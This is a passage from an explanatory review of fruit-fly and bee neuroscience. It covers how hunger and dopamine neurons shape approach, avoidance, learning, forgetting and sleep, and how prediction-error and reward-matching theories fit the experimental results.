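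Sensitivity to hunger is weak evidence for a common estimate of value because it can arise before an odour signal reaches the lateral horn or mushroom body. Devineni and Scaplen (2022), in *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, describe how hunger strengthens the output of smell neurons that promote approach to vinegar and weakens that of others that promote avoidance. A hungry fly would therefore approach vinegar more readily even if nothing later in the pathway compared the value of food with anything else.

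Such adjustments can be specific. In *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (November 2026) placed male flies in narrow lanes where they had to cross a grid that delivered 75-volt shocks to reach yeast-rich food. About 70% of flies starved for 24 hours crossed within five minutes, but few fed flies did. Starved flies stayed back when there was no food to smell, so hunger had not simply made them indifferent to shock.

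Bodas and colleagues traced the effect to lateral horn neurons called PV5K1. Leucokinin, a hunger-related signalling molecule, strengthens these neurons' response to food odour, and the neurons suppress cells elsewhere in the brain that drive avoidance of shock. In starved flies, those cells responded normally to shock without food odour, but much less when food odour was present. Activating PV5K1 neurons made fed flies cross more readily, but only if they could smell food.

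The circuit that Bodas and colleagues propose does not include the mushroom body. Hungry flies thus seem to weigh food against shock in one place and food against CO2 in another, as one would expect of separately adjusted reflexes. Bräcker's results with octanol suggest the same. Starved flies approached vinegar mixed with CO2, but did not overcome their aversion when he replaced the CO2 with octanol. However, octanol may have been more repellent at the concentration he used, and the separate circuits could contribute to a shared estimate downstream.

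The main argument for a common comparison is that learned and inherited signals converge. The PD2 neurons combine the two, and Lewis found that flies' responses to the mixture looked like the sum of an attraction and an aversion. But adding two drives does not require a general measure of value. The PD2 neurons matter for attraction to vinegar but not to isoamyl acetate, another food-like odour, so they cannot be where the fly evaluates food odours in general.

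A behavioural test could separate the two accounts by checking whether the fly's trade-offs are consistent. Suppose that, for flies starved for a day, a certain strength of vinegar exactly offsets 0.1% CO2, so that half of them enter the arm with the mixture and half choose plain air. Suppose the same vinegar also exactly offsets a 40-volt shock. If the fly uses one scale of value, the CO2 and the shock must be equally bad, and flies forced to choose between them should split evenly. An odour paired with sugar until it exactly offsets the CO2 should also offset the shock. If the fly instead relies on separately adjusted reflexes, both tests could give any result.

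Agreement in the T-maze would not be enough, because two reflexes competing for control of the same steering muscles might also produce it. The trade-offs would have to hold for other behaviours, such as how long a fly keeps feeding when conditions turn unpleasant, and shift together as the fly becomes full. Recordings could add evidence if they revealed neurons whose activity tracked an option's overall value, whether the attraction was innate or learned and whatever the threat. Silencing those neurons should then disrupt all the trade-offs but leave the fly able to approach vinegar or avoid CO2 when either is presented alone.

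## Experiments that switch dopamine neurons on and off

A recording can show that a dopamine neuron fires when a fly tastes sugar, but researchers have to switch the neuron on or off to find out whether the fly needs that activity to learn. They then have to separate several effects dopamine might have. It might *teach*, in the sense already described. It might *motivate*, making the fly pursue something more persistently now. Or it might only make the fly *move*, changing how fast it walks or how often it turns, whatever it is pursuing.

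### Control by heat and light

To control a chosen group of neurons, researchers breed flies that carry two added genes. One, called the driver, is active only in the chosen cells. It switches on the other, which codes for a protein that lets researchers make those cells fire or fall silent. Some of these proteins respond to heat. One is a channel that makes the neuron fire by opening when the fly warms up. Another blocks transmission, as in the experiments on PD2 neurons in the lateral horn.

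Light works faster than heat and allows more precise timing. Under red light, a channel called Chrimson lets positive ions into a neuron and makes it fire. Under green or blue light, a channel called GtACR lets chloride in and silences the neuron. Flies that carry only one of the two added genes serve as controls. If they respond as strongly as flies with both, the heat or light itself caused the behaviour.

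Activating a neuron tests whether its activity is enough to produce an effect, and silencing it tests whether the effect depends on that activity. The results can differ. For example, if two neurons can each produce the same effect, activating either is enough, but silencing only one may change nothing.

### Replacing shock and sugar

In 2009, Claridge-Chang and colleagues activated flies' dopamine neurons artificially instead of giving electric shocks. The neurons carried a channel that ATP opens, and flashes of light released ATP inside the flies. Flies that smelled an odour during the flashes later avoided it. The team traced the effect to the PPL1 cluster by comparing driver lines.

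In 2012, Liu and colleagues and Burke and colleagues both did the same for reward, making an odour attractive by pairing it with activation of PAM neurons instead of sugar. Liu and colleagues also found that PAM neurons respond to sugar and that flies learn poorly from sugar when the neurons' output is blocked. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that PAM neurons provide the teaching signal in natural learning than the activation results alone.

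Activating output neurons attracts or repels flies without any training. Aso and colleagues (2014) showed this in *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* by lighting part of an arena, so that the light activated a fly's output neurons only while the fly was there. Activating several types together combined their effects. Later work shows that dopamine neurons influence what a fly does now as well as what it will do later, so their role is less distinct from that of output neurons than these experiments suggest.

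### Enduring shocks and neglecting food

Jovanoski and colleagues suspected that activating neurons for several kinds of reward at once would create an unusually strong memory. They starved flies for 20 to 26 hours, then presented one odour alone for two minutes. After 30 seconds of clean air, the flies smelled a second odour for two minutes while pulses of red light activated their reward neurons. The flies then chose between the two odours in a T-maze. The arm with the light-paired odour delivered a 1.5-second, 90-volt shock every five seconds.

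About half the light-trained flies entered the shocked arm, whether the test lasted 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and they did not show the growing avoidance seen in sugar-trained flies. The genetic controls avoided the shock, so the red light alone could not explain the result. In a separate 60-second comparison, the light-trained flies preferred the shocked arm, while sugar-trained flies and flies that had received no reward avoided it.

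The even split here means that the odour's attraction roughly cancelled the flies' aversion to the shock, although an even split normally means no preference. When Jovanoski and colleagues separated flies by their first choice and tested them again, about half of each group chose the shocked arm. This gives no sign of a compulsive minority, because flies fixated on the odour should have returned to the shocked arm much more often than flies that had learned little.

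The driver line in these first experiments labelled about 130 PAM neurons but also many other cells. According to gene-expression data, only 16.7% of the labelled cells released dopamine. Jovanoski and colleagues therefore used a more selective combination of genes to target PAM neurons in the β′2 and γ4 compartments. Activating these neurons produced the same resistance to shock, even in flies that had eaten. Preventing the channel from forming in PAM neurons weakened the effect, but preventing it in the ventral nerve cord did not. Narrower lines that labelled only some of the β′2 and γ4 neurons did not reproduce the effect, which seems to require activating enough neurons of both types together.

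Another test set the light-paired odour against food. One arm held that odour and blank paper, and the other held the second odour and dried sugar. Starved flies that had received no reward in training went towards the sugar, and sugar-trained flies split evenly between the arms. Light-trained flies strongly preferred the light-paired odour.

Further tests suggest that the flies' behaviour had causes other than an overpowering desire for the artificial reward. Two minutes of activation without any odour made flies less likely to avoid shock. This effect lasted at least ten minutes and was gone after an hour. The flies in the main experiment chose immediately after training, so they were probably less averse to shock as well as more attracted to the odour. Activation without an odour also made starved flies approach sugar less, as if they had already eaten.

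In another experiment, flies learned to associate one odour with light and another with sugar, and they preferred the odour paired with light. This is better evidence that activation creates a stronger learned attraction, because reduced fear of shock can't explain this preference. But the satiety-like effect could still have contributed, since flies normally act on a memory of sugar only when they are hungry.

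Jovanoski and colleagues explain the reduced shock avoidance by proposing that reward neurons indirectly suppress punishment neurons. Silencing the reward neurons while flies smelled an odour taught them to avoid it, but this effect mostly disappeared when the experimenters also silenced dopamine neurons that included the PPL1 cluster. Silencing PPL1 neurons alone made untrained flies avoid shock less. PPL1 neurons therefore affect the immediate response to shock as well as learning about it.

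Reward neurons rarely, if ever, all fire together in natural conditions. The β′2 and γ4 neurons receive input from 1,718 other neurons, not counting several groups such as the Kenyon cells. Hunger strengthens their response to sugar, and thirst strengthens the response of γ4 neurons to water. According to the Centre for Neural Circuits and Behaviour's *Flies neglect food and endure shocks to seek a dopamine reward* (2023), artificial activation bypasses these controls. Two minutes of real sugar did not reduce starved flies' avoidance of shock. The experiment shows how strong a dopamine-driven memory can become, but not that sugar normally produces anything similar.

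### Aversive now, attractive later

Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*, gave each fly two identical sources of sugar for an hour. Whenever the fly touched one of them, red light activated its PAM neurons for 1.5 seconds. The flies ate much less from that source, whether they had gone without food for one day or two, although the researchers had expected activation to make them eat more. Silencing PAM neurons also reduced feeding, though less strongly, so a normal level of activity may support eating while too much suppresses it.

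To test whether flies avoided the source because the light made them walk away, Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues immobilised flies and touched their mouthparts with sugar. Activation still made the flies extend the proboscis less often. In a circular arena, flies avoided the two quadrants where light activated their PAM neurons. When light filled the whole arena for five seconds, they walked faster and turned more, and kept doing so after it went off. Yet when the same neurons fired during an odour, the flies later preferred that odour.

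The driver line in this study is supposed to cover the whole PAM population, but Jovanoski and colleagues say it covers about 90 neurons, fewer than the 130 in their own first line. Four narrower lines, each labelling a different subset, all taught flies to approach an odour, but none made them avoid the light, and two made them prefer it. Another subset increased feeding without teaching an attraction to odours. A dopamine neuron's immediate effect on behaviour therefore cannot be inferred from what it teaches.

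Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues propose that the full population produces both effects through the output neurons that promote avoidance. Dopamine neurons may excite these output neurons directly, which would make the fly leave. The later attraction would come from weaker Kenyon cell synapses onto the same output neurons, as in ordinary reward training.

The earlier example of odour A, which at first drives approach and avoidance by 10 units each, shows how this could work. Suppose activating the dopamine neurons directly adds 20 units of avoidance. While the odour is present and the light is on, the total is 10 − (10 + 20) = −20, and the fly leaves. Training lowers the odour's own avoidance drive from 10 units to 2. Later, when the odour is present with the light off, the total is 10 − 2 = +8, and the fly approaches.

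If the light comes on again during the trained odour, the total is 10 − (2 + 20) = −12. The model therefore predicts that the fly will still leave, but less strongly than it would with light alone. In the experiment, adding light to the trained odour abolished the odour's attraction, and flies avoided the combination about as much as light alone. This would fit the model if the direct effect of the light is so strong that the learned change barely matters. To confirm the mechanism, researchers would need to record the output neurons during activation.

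The immediate aversion is disputed. Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues report that Mohammad and colleagues found the opposite with the same driver line: their flies preferred the light. Differences in the flies' sex and hunger do not seem to explain the conflict, but the test chambers also differed in shape. The learned attraction is much better established. If the aversion is real, it raises a problem for the reward theory of desire, because the signal that teaches a fly to approach an odour can repel the fly while the signal lasts.

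### Single dopamine neurons in larvae

Only eight pairs of dopamine neurons reach the larva's mushroom bodies, so researchers can control identified pairs one at a time. Four pairs belong to a cluster that signals reward, and the other four (DAN-c1, DAN-d1, DAN-f1 and DAN-g1) belong to the DL1 cluster, which signals punishment.

In *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila*, Weber and colleagues (2025) activated each DL1 pair while larvae smelled an odour. Activating DAN-f1 or DAN-g1 was enough to make the larvae later prefer another odour. Activating DAN-d1 had no such effect. The result for DAN-c1 was unclear because the larvae differed from only one of the two control groups.

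When larvae learned to associate an odour with concentrated salt, silencing the DAN-g1 pair during training slightly weakened the memory, but silencing any other pair alone had no effect. Destroying single pairs had no effect either. Destroying DAN-f1 and DAN-g1 together weakened the memory after one round of training, but not after three. The salt signal therefore seems to be spread across several neurons.

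DAN-f1 is the clearest example of how activation experiments can mislead. Activating it can replace punishment, but in recordings it did not respond to salt, and sugar reduced its activity. A researcher who had only activated DAN-f1 might have concluded that it signals salt to the mushroom body. Weber and colleagues suggest that it carries information about other kinds of punishment. For example, it responds when researchers activate neurons that detect harmful touch.

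Toshima, Behrad and colleagues (2026), in *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations*, found that even the kind of memory formed was easy to misidentify. They activated a neuron during an odour in one group of larvae, and at a different time from the odour in another. The usual memory score compares the two groups, so a difference can arise either because the first group has learned to avoid the odour or because the second has learned that the odour means safety.

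To distinguish safety memory from punishment memory, Toshima and colleagues compared both groups with the genetic controls. Activating DAN-d1, DAN-f1 or DAN-g1 alone produced only a safety memory, but activating DAN-f1 and DAN-g1 together also produced a punishment memory. Weber and colleagues had given larvae a choice between an odour paired with activation and one presented without it, so attraction to the safe odour could explain some or all of their result.

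The same dopamine neurons affected whether larvae used a memory, as well as whether they formed one. After training with DAN-d1 or DAN-f1, larvae showed the safety memory only if that neuron was active again during the test. Larvae trained with real quinine, which is bitter, likewise act on the memory only when quinine is present. This makes sense if the memory helps them escape from something unpleasant.

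Activating DAN-d1 or DAN-g1 also made larvae bend more and crawl more slowly, while activating DAN-f1 did not. When Toshima and colleagues activated a broad group of dopamine neurons, a drug that blocks dopamine production largely removed these effects. In odour tests with the same neurons, a larva's bending and speed did not predict its later preference, which suggests that the movement effects did not create the apparent memories.

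Results from larvae add to the disagreement about adults. Activating three of the four pairs of larval reward neurons together made larvae crawl faster and straighter, and larvae preferred places where these neurons were active. The larval reward neurons die during metamorphosis and about 120 new PAM neurons replace them, so activating the adult neurons might not have the same immediate effect.

Details of method also affected the results. Light ten times stronger abolished the memory that DAN-d1 produced. With a different light-sensitive channel, larvae could use memories in the dark that they could otherwise use only when the neurons were activated again. A failure to find an effect may therefore mean only that the stimulation was too strong or badly timed.

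### Dopamine in the search for food

Silencing is a better guide to natural motivation because it removes activity that the animal produces itself. *Dopamine modulation of sensory processing and adaptive behavior in flies* describes an experiment by Sayin and colleagues in which hungry flies on a treadmill followed a food odour without reaching food. Flies normally persist, but silencing some dopamine neurons in the PPL1 and PPL2 clusters greatly reduced their tracking. The PPL1 cluster mostly signals punishment in learning, so the label "punishment neuron" doesn't fully describe what its cells do.

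Dopamine outside the mushroom body can also affect feeding. The same review reports that a single dopamine neuron in the taste centre controls whether the fly extends its proboscis to begin eating. This affects action more directly than changing an odour's learned value does.

Research on honeybees raises the question of whether dopamine produces *wanting*, the motivation to seek a reward. Psychologists distinguish wanting from *liking*, the pleasure of receiving the reward, and from learning about it. *When the society dictates food search* (Carvalho da Silva, Bestea and colleagues, 2024) describes how Huang and colleagues measured dopamine in the brains of individual bees at different stages of a foraging trip. Dopamine was high when bees left the hive and when they reached a known food source, and lower after they had fed. It rose again during the waggle dance, which returning bees use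 to tell other foragers where the food is.

Huang and colleagues also found that bees foraged less when given drugs that block dopamine signalling. Raising dopamine made partly fed bees respond more to food and improved their learning and memory. Hunger also raised dopamine, although foragers mainly collect food for the colony. These results support the idea that dopamine helps motivate bees to search for food.

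Later work linked dopamine to danger. Bees that encountered hornets at a feeder foraged less, and some used stop signals to interrupt dances advertising the feeder. Carvalho da Silva and colleagues report that dopamine was lower in bees that met hornets and in bees that only received the stop signals. So a warning from another bee can reduce both dopamine and foraging.

Huang and colleagues' interpretation remains contested. In *Comment on "Food wanting is mediated by transient activation of dopaminergic signaling"*, Barron, Fahrbach and colleagues (2023) argued that concerns about the study's measurements and drug experiments needed to be addressed before its conclusions gained broad acceptance. Su and Giurfa (2023), in *Response to comment on Food Wanting is Mediated by Transient Activation*, wrote that the criticism focused on how the study measured dopamine and also proposed alternative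 explanations of the data.

The chemical method measures the dopamine in brain tissue, including dopamine stored inside cells, so it does not show how much the neurons release or whether they release it in the mushroom body. The results may also reflect changes in movement rather than motivation. Researchers had earlier linked high dopamine in dancing bees to the control of locomotion and sensory processing, and a drug that reduces foraging could do so by impairing movement.

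Mesa's *Dopamine Drives Bee Desires* reports the researchers' suggestion that dopamine may help trigger a pleasant memory of food during the dance. But higher dopamine could accompany renewed motivation without any pleasure, since wanting and liking can occur separately. Researchers could test for motivation itself by blocking dopamine in particular neurons just before a bee leaves for a familiar feeder. If the bee still flew, fed and remembered normally but made fewer trips, a loss of motivation would explain the change better than a failure to move or learn.

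## Recordings of dopamine neurons during movement, novelty, sleep and forgetting

The bee experiments could not separate motivation from movement. In fruit flies, researchers can record from identified dopamine neurons while the fly walks or smells an odour, without giving it sugar or a shock. Most of these experiments use a fluorescent calcium sensor and a microscope above the head of a tethered fly. The recordings show that dopamine neurons are often active when there is nothing obvious to reward or punish.

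### Walking and following an odour

Cohn and colleagues (2015), working in Vanessa Ruta's laboratory at Rockefeller University, noticed that dopamine neurons involved in learning also fired as flies moved, even without a reward. The activity might have reflected leg movements or depended on what the fly was doing when it moved. Zolin, Cohn and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent representations of movement in Drosophila dopaminergic reinforcement pathways*, tested this with flies walking on a ball while a stream of air brought them attractive odours such as apple cider vinegar.

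According to Rockefeller University's *Dopamine’s many roles, explained*, the neurons' activity closely followed the flies' movements when they were purposefully tracking an odour, but not when they were wandering. It mainly reflected the aspects of movement that helped a fly follow the odour, which varied with how the fly navigated. Levinson notes in an account of the study that some signals came early enough to predict what the fly would do next. Suppressing the neurons weakened tracking even in starving flies, and activating them made fully fed flies pursue an odour they would otherwise have ignored.

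Ruta's team concludes that the activity reflects the motivation or goal behind the movement, which goes slightly beyond what the recordings show. A neuron's activity would also follow movement only during tracking if the neuron combined an odour signal with a steering command, without representing food as the goal.

Dopamine neurons outside the mushroom body's lobes follow walking more simply. Marquis and Wilson (2022), in *Locomotor and olfactory responses in dopamine neurons of the Drosophila superior-lateral brain*, recorded three types that together cover the lateral horn and a neighbouring region. All three became more active just after a fly began to walk, and their activity then rose and fell with its speed. In one type, PPM1/2-1, speed alone explained nearly 60% of the variation in activity in many flies. The changes in activity lagged the changes in speed by about 300 milliseconds,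 so these neurons are probably responding to walking rather than controlling it.

These neurons' responses to odours were hard to predict from the wiring map. The largest input to PPM1/2-1 comes from a mushroom body output neuron that carries odour signals, yet PPM1/2-1 almost never responded to odours. The other two types responded, but in some flies the response faded with repeated exposure to the odour. The same identifiable neuron could also combine speed and odour differently in different flies.

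### New and familiar odours

Hattori and colleagues (2017) found that a new odour strongly activates the output neurons of the mushroom body's α′3 compartment and triggers an alerting response in the fly. When the odour is repeated several times, the neurons soon respond much less. Activating these neurons with light triggers the alerting response without a new odour, and silencing them removes it.

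This is a form of learning without reward or punishment. *Postsynaptic plasticity of cholinergic synapses* explains that the odour activates both the Kenyon cells and the compartment's dopamine neurons, so it is both the cue and the teaching signal. By the simple learning rule given earlier, each exposure weakens the synapses that carry that odour's signal. *A neural theory for counting memories* adds that the synapses of inactive Kenyon cells strengthen slightly at the same time. If each exposure halved the strength of the active synapses, an output response of 10 units would fall to 5 and then to 2.5, while other odours would still seem new.

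In *Prior experience conditionally inhibits the expression of new learning in Drosophila*, spaced exposure to an odour increased the response of dopamine neurons in the α3 and γ2α′1 compartments, the opposite of the effect in α′3. The output neurons of those two compartments responded less to the odour, and flies began to avoid it. Blocking either set of output neurons abolished this avoidance. A dopamine response that grows with repetition can't signal novelty, so the α′3 result does not extend to the whole mushroom body.

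### Activity that erases memories

Berry, Cervantes-Sandoval and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Is Required for Learning and Forgetting in Drosophila*, imaged MP1 and MV1, two dopamine neurons of the PPL1 cluster, in awake flies. The two neurons were active in synchrony both before and after the flies learned about an odour. Increasing the activity of a small group of dopamine neurons after training made the flies forget faster, and reducing it made them forget more slowly.

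The effect applied to memories of both reward and punishment, so the ongoing activity seems more likely to erase memories than to act as a weak punishment. A weak punishment should have reduced attraction to an odour but not aversion to it.

Dopamine seems to act through different receptors in learning and forgetting. R&D World reports that the dDA1 receptor is responsible for acquiring memories and the DAMB receptor for forgetting them. These receptors are also called DopR1 and DopR2, which Handler linked to the weakening and strengthening of Kenyon cell synapses, respectively. Ongoing dopamine might therefore erase a memory by restoring synapses that training had weakened, although this is an inference from two separate sets of experiments.

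### Rest, sleep and arousal

Ron Davis's laboratory, which made the forgetting recordings, later found that the dopamine neurons' ongoing activity rose strongly when flies walked and fell when they rested (*Sleep Facilitates Memory by Blocking Dopamine Neuron-Mediated Forgetting*, 2015). Treatments that made flies sleepier reduced this activity and helped them retain memories. Jacob Berry, the first author, told Newswise that sleep protects a new memory partly by quieting these neurons. A fly that keeps walking after training may therefore forget sooner, even if nothing good or bad happens to it.

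Dopamine neurons on the reward side also link sleep and memory. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Brief disruption of activity in a subset of dopaminergic neurons during consolidation*, studied the PAM neurons that reach the α1 compartment. These neurons inhibit the DPM neurons, a pair of large cells that extend through all the lobes and help make memories last. When Yan and colleagues activated the α1 neurons for an hour after sugar training, the flies remembered less a day later. Starved flies also slept less, and in shorter stretches, the night after the activation. A sleep-promoting drug restored both sleep and memory, which suggests the lost sleep caused much of the forgetting.

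Yan and colleagues also followed the neurons' natural activity for three hours after training in freely moving flies. They gave the cells a gene for a light-emitting enzyme, which the cells produce when their calcium rises. DPM activity fell markedly after the first hour in trained flies. The paper's abstract describes a synchronised change in both kinds of neuron, but activity in the α1 neurons did not differ significantly from its baseline. The recording is therefore good evidence that DPM neurons become less active after learning, but weak evidence that the α1 neurons cause this.

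Dopamine also affects wakefulness directly. *The use of Drosophila to study sleep impairments in stimulant use disorder* describes how dopamine from PAM neurons activates output neurons that keep the fly awake, and how dopamine suppresses sleep through many other groups of cells across the brain. Devineni and Scaplen describe an experiment in which repeated strong puffs of air made flies walk more for about ten minutes, and left them easily startled even after their walking had returned to normal. This aroused state requires dopamine signalling in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure near the centre of the brain, but the experiment doesn't show when the neurons release the dopamine.

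### Does the label "reward signal" fit?

Researchers labelled dopamine neurons as reward or punishment neurons because they studied them with sugar, shock and memory tests. If they had started with flies on treadmills, they might have called many of the same cells movement neurons. One objection is that a signal that varies with walking, novelty and sleep as well as sugar is not a reward signal, and that calling it one reads a theory into the data. The objection matters for the reward theory of desire, which depends on being able to tell when a learning system is treating something as a reward.

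The other activity appears to be more than noise that the circuit ignores. Zolin and colleagues found that activity linked to movement causes dopamine release, and that disturbing dopamine signalling changes how strongly flies track an odour. *Dopaminergic neurons dynamically update sensory values during olfactory maneuver* (2023) reported that odours presented without reward or punishment to flies in a flight simulator produced dopamine-dependent changes in the output neurons.

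Researchers who study mammals have the same dispute. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* describes how Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze. Some neurons responded to visual cues and others to movement, a pattern that the standard reward prediction error theory could not explain. Many researchers responded by extending the theory. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposes a rival theory, objects that with suitable inputs a prediction-error model "could literally fit everything". An extended theory is useful only if some recording could be evidence against it.

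### Prediction errors about more than reward

One extension of the prediction-error account allows the prediction to be about something other than reward. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) argue that a generalised prediction error can explain dopamine responses to sensations and movements in mammals. For example, an action error could be the difference between what the animal does and what it usually does in that situation, and a sensory error could be the difference between the odour that arrives and the odour the animal expects. Gershman and colleagues accept that other findings seem to need a fundamentally different explanation.

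In flies, this account fits dopamine responses to novelty better than those during walking. An unfamiliar odour is by definition poorly predicted, and the α′3 dopamine neuron responds less as the odour becomes familiar. But fatigue could produce the same decline. Researchers could distinguish the two by presenting an odour at regular intervals and then omitting it. If the neuron signals a prediction error, its activity should fall below its usual level when the odour fails to arrive, whereas fatigue should cause no such dip.

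The walking signals are harder to explain as errors. The neurons that Marquis and Wilson recorded stayed active as flies walked, and their activity tracked the speed itself, whereas an error signal should fade when the speed is steady and easy to predict. But calcium sensors respond slowly and could blur a series of brief error signals into an apparent record of speed. A better test would change the consequences of a movement without changing the movement. If the virtual odour suddenly stopped responding to the fly's turns, a neuron that signals errors about those consequences should respond differently to the same turn.

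Flies show something like a prediction error when an expected punishment does not arrive. In *Dopaminergic mechanism underlying reward-encoding of punishment omission during reversal learning in Drosophila*, McCurdy, Sareen and colleagues (2021) used live imaging to study reward-related dopamine neurons that become active in this case. This supports a role for expectation in the fly's dopamine system, but it does not show that dopamine signals during walking are also prediction errors.

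Marquis and Wilson suggest that the dopamine activity they recorded could instead control when the brain learns, by speeding up changes at synapses while the fly is moving and likely to meet something new. Joshua Dudman and colleagues make a similar proposal for mice, in which dopamine sets the rate of learning rather than signaling an error. In flies, walking fast during training should strengthen both learned attraction and learned aversion if it raises the rate of learning, but should strengthen attraction and weaken aversion if it adds to a reward signal. Researchers would need to record the dopamine neurons during training to check that walking had changed their activity.

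### A separate error for each neuron

Daw, Witten and colleagues explain the mouse recordings by dividing a single reward prediction error among many neurons. In this *vector* account, the animal describes its situation with a set of features, such as the strength of an odour or its own speed. Each feature has a weight that reflects how much reward it predicts, and each dopamine neuron receives information about only some of the features. In the simplest version, with one feature per neuron, neuron *i* signals

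δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ′ − φᵢ)

Here r is the reward, N is the number of neurons, wᵢ is the weight of feature i, φᵢ and φᵢ′ are the feature's values now and a moment later, and γ is the discount on later reward. The neurons' signals add up to the ordinary reward prediction error.

Suppose there are two neurons and no discounting (γ = 1). The first neuron follows odour strength, with a weight of 3, and the second follows walking speed, with a weight of 1. If the odour rises from 1 to 2 while the speed falls from 3 to 1, the first neuron signals +3 and the second −2. Their sum, +1, equals the rise in total predicted reward from 6 to 7. A researcher who recorded only the second neuron would probably conclude that it signals movement. If a reward of 4 then arrives while both features stay the same, each neuron signals +2.

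Some findings in flies fit this account. Jovanoski and colleagues found that reward-related dopamine neurons receive very varied inputs, as the account requires. The neurons that Zolin and colleagues recorded followed the movements that mattered for reaching the odour, as one would expect if useful movements have larger weights.

The mouse model, however, assumes that every neuron receives the same reward signal and that dopamine spreads widely enough to mix the separate errors before they change synapses. Neither assumption fits the fly's separate compartments. A version for flies would have to let each compartment learn from its own error. The theory allows this, but the errors would no longer add up to one signal that teaches the whole circuit.

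The vector account's most useful prediction is that a neuron's response to a feature should change when the feature's link to reward changes. In the mouse maze, mice had to turn towards the side where they had seen more towers. Neurons that responded to towers responded more when a new tower made the likely choice more certain than when it made it less certain. A similar experiment could reward flies first for walking fast and then for walking slowly. According to the vector account, the response of a neuron that follows speed should shrink and then reverse, even when the fly walks exactly as before. If the response stays the same, the neuron is probably signalling speed.

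### Different jobs in different compartments

Different dopamine neurons may signal different things. The α′3 compartment could deal with novelty, α1 with long-term memory and sleep, and others with sugar or shock. The fly's anatomy and the differences among the larva's punishment neurons support this view, which needs no theory from mammals.

But some dopamine neurons have more than one function. MV1, the dopamine neuron of the γ2α′1 compartment, promotes forgetting, and activity in that compartment also rises as an odour becomes familiar. The single larval neurons that Toshima and colleagues activated both drove learning and controlled movement. In mammals, researchers generally attribute these two functions to different populations of dopamine neurons.

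A pattern of activity across compartments could also carry information about value, even if no single neuron carried a pure reward signal. *Valence and State-Dependent Population Coding in Dopaminergic Neurons* imaged many of the mushroom body's dopamine neurons together and found that their combined activity reflected whether an odour was innately attractive or repellent. *Systematic analysis of mushroom body-innervating dopaminergic neuron activity in different physiological states* (2025) made related measurements in hungry and thirsty flies.

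To test the division of labour, researchers would have to record all the compartments in the same fly while it walked, smelled new and familiar odours, and tasted sugar. They would also have to measure which synapses changed each time. If walking and sugar produced the same dopamine activity in a compartment but changed its synapses differently, something besides dopamine would have to explain the difference, such as the timing of the odour or the fly's internal state. If the synaptic changes were also the same, the circuit would not be distinguishing walking from sugar, at least in that compartment.

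## Behavioural tests of whether flies learn from prediction errors

Researchers can also look for signs of prediction errors in what flies learn. A learner that uses these errors corrects its prediction by a fraction of the error on each trial. Suppose a fly receives sugar worth 8 units with odour A and corrects half the error each time. Its prediction rises from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7, so each trial adds less than the one before. If the experimenter then leaves out the sugar, the error is 0 − 7 = −7 and the prediction falls to 3.5. This loss of a learned response is called *extinction*. Suppose instead that the prediction has reached 8 and the experimenter presents odour B together with A before the same sugar. There is then no error, so the fly should learn nothing about B, an effect called *blocking*.

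Learning that slows over repeated trials is weak evidence that flies use prediction errors, because a synapse that can only weaken must also change less as it nears zero. A better test is to increase the reward once learning has levelled off. As Webb notes, a learner that uses prediction errors should then improve further, whereas a synapse that has reached its limit can't change any more. Such a learner's prediction should also depend on how often a reward comes, settling near the average if sugar follows an odour on only some trials.

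### Matching choices to rewards

Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, tested sensitivity to reward rate in single flies. Each trial began with the fly in one arm of a Y-shaped arena, with clean air in that arm and a different odour in each of the other two. A choice counted only when the fly reached a zone at the far end of an arm, so it could enter an arm and turn back without choosing. On rewarded trials, half a second of red light then activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons. The chosen arm switched to clean air, the two odours went at random to the other arms, and the next trial began. The fly ate no sugar, so it did not fill up over hundreds of trials. Flies whose Kenyon cells lacked the DopR1 dopamine receptor showed no detectable learning in the arena, so the task depends on the mushroom body.

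On each trial, each odour had a set probability of gaining a reward, which stayed available until the fly collected it. If that probability is 0.2, the chance that a reward is waiting after five trials is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The fly can therefore benefit from trying the poorer odour now and then.

In the main experiment, 18 flies each completed three blocks of 80 trials. The reward probabilities changed only between blocks. The flies divided their choices between the odours in roughly the same ratio as the rewards they received, as Richard Herrnstein's 1961 matching law predicts. For example, a fly that earns 30 rewards from odour A and 10 from odour B should choose A 60 times out of 80. The flies' choices were slightly more even than the law predicts, as is common in other species.

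Rewards from several trials back influenced the flies' choices, and a statistical model that used the last 15 trials predicted those choices better than one that used only the last. On average, the memory that best fitted the choices had a timescale of seven trials, so a reward seven trials back counted about 37% as much as the latest one. A fly might come close to matching without storing any average, by repeating a choice that has just brought a reward and switching after one that has not, but this win-stay, lose-switch rule predicted individual decisions poorly.

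### A learning rule that includes expected reward

The learning rule given earlier, in which dopamine weakens the synapses of active Kenyon cells, can't produce matching if dopamine signals only the reward. Every reward weakens some synapses and nothing strengthens them. Both odours bring some reward, so the synapses for both eventually reach their lower limit and the fly chooses the two odours about equally often.

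Rajagopalan and colleagues adapted a theory by Loewenstein and Seung in which the reward is compared with its recent average:

Δw = −η × k × (R − E)

Here R is the reward on this trial and E is the running average of recent rewards. As before, w is the synapse's strength, η is the learning rate and k is the Kenyon cell's activity. The synapses drive an output neuron that makes the fly reject the odour. If E is 0.5, a reward of 1 weakens the synapses, and the absence of a reward strengthens them by the same amount. On average, the synapses stop changing only when each odour yields 0.5 rewards per choice. A fly that earns 30 rewards from 60 choices of A and 10 from 20 choices of B has reached that point, and its choices match its rewards, with A accounting for three quarters of each.

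On average, this rule fitted the 18 flies better than the rule without E. The simpler rule fitted some flies better, and these flies tended to match less closely. Rules that compared the odour signal with its own average also fitted well, so finding out where the expectation enters the rule required an intervention.

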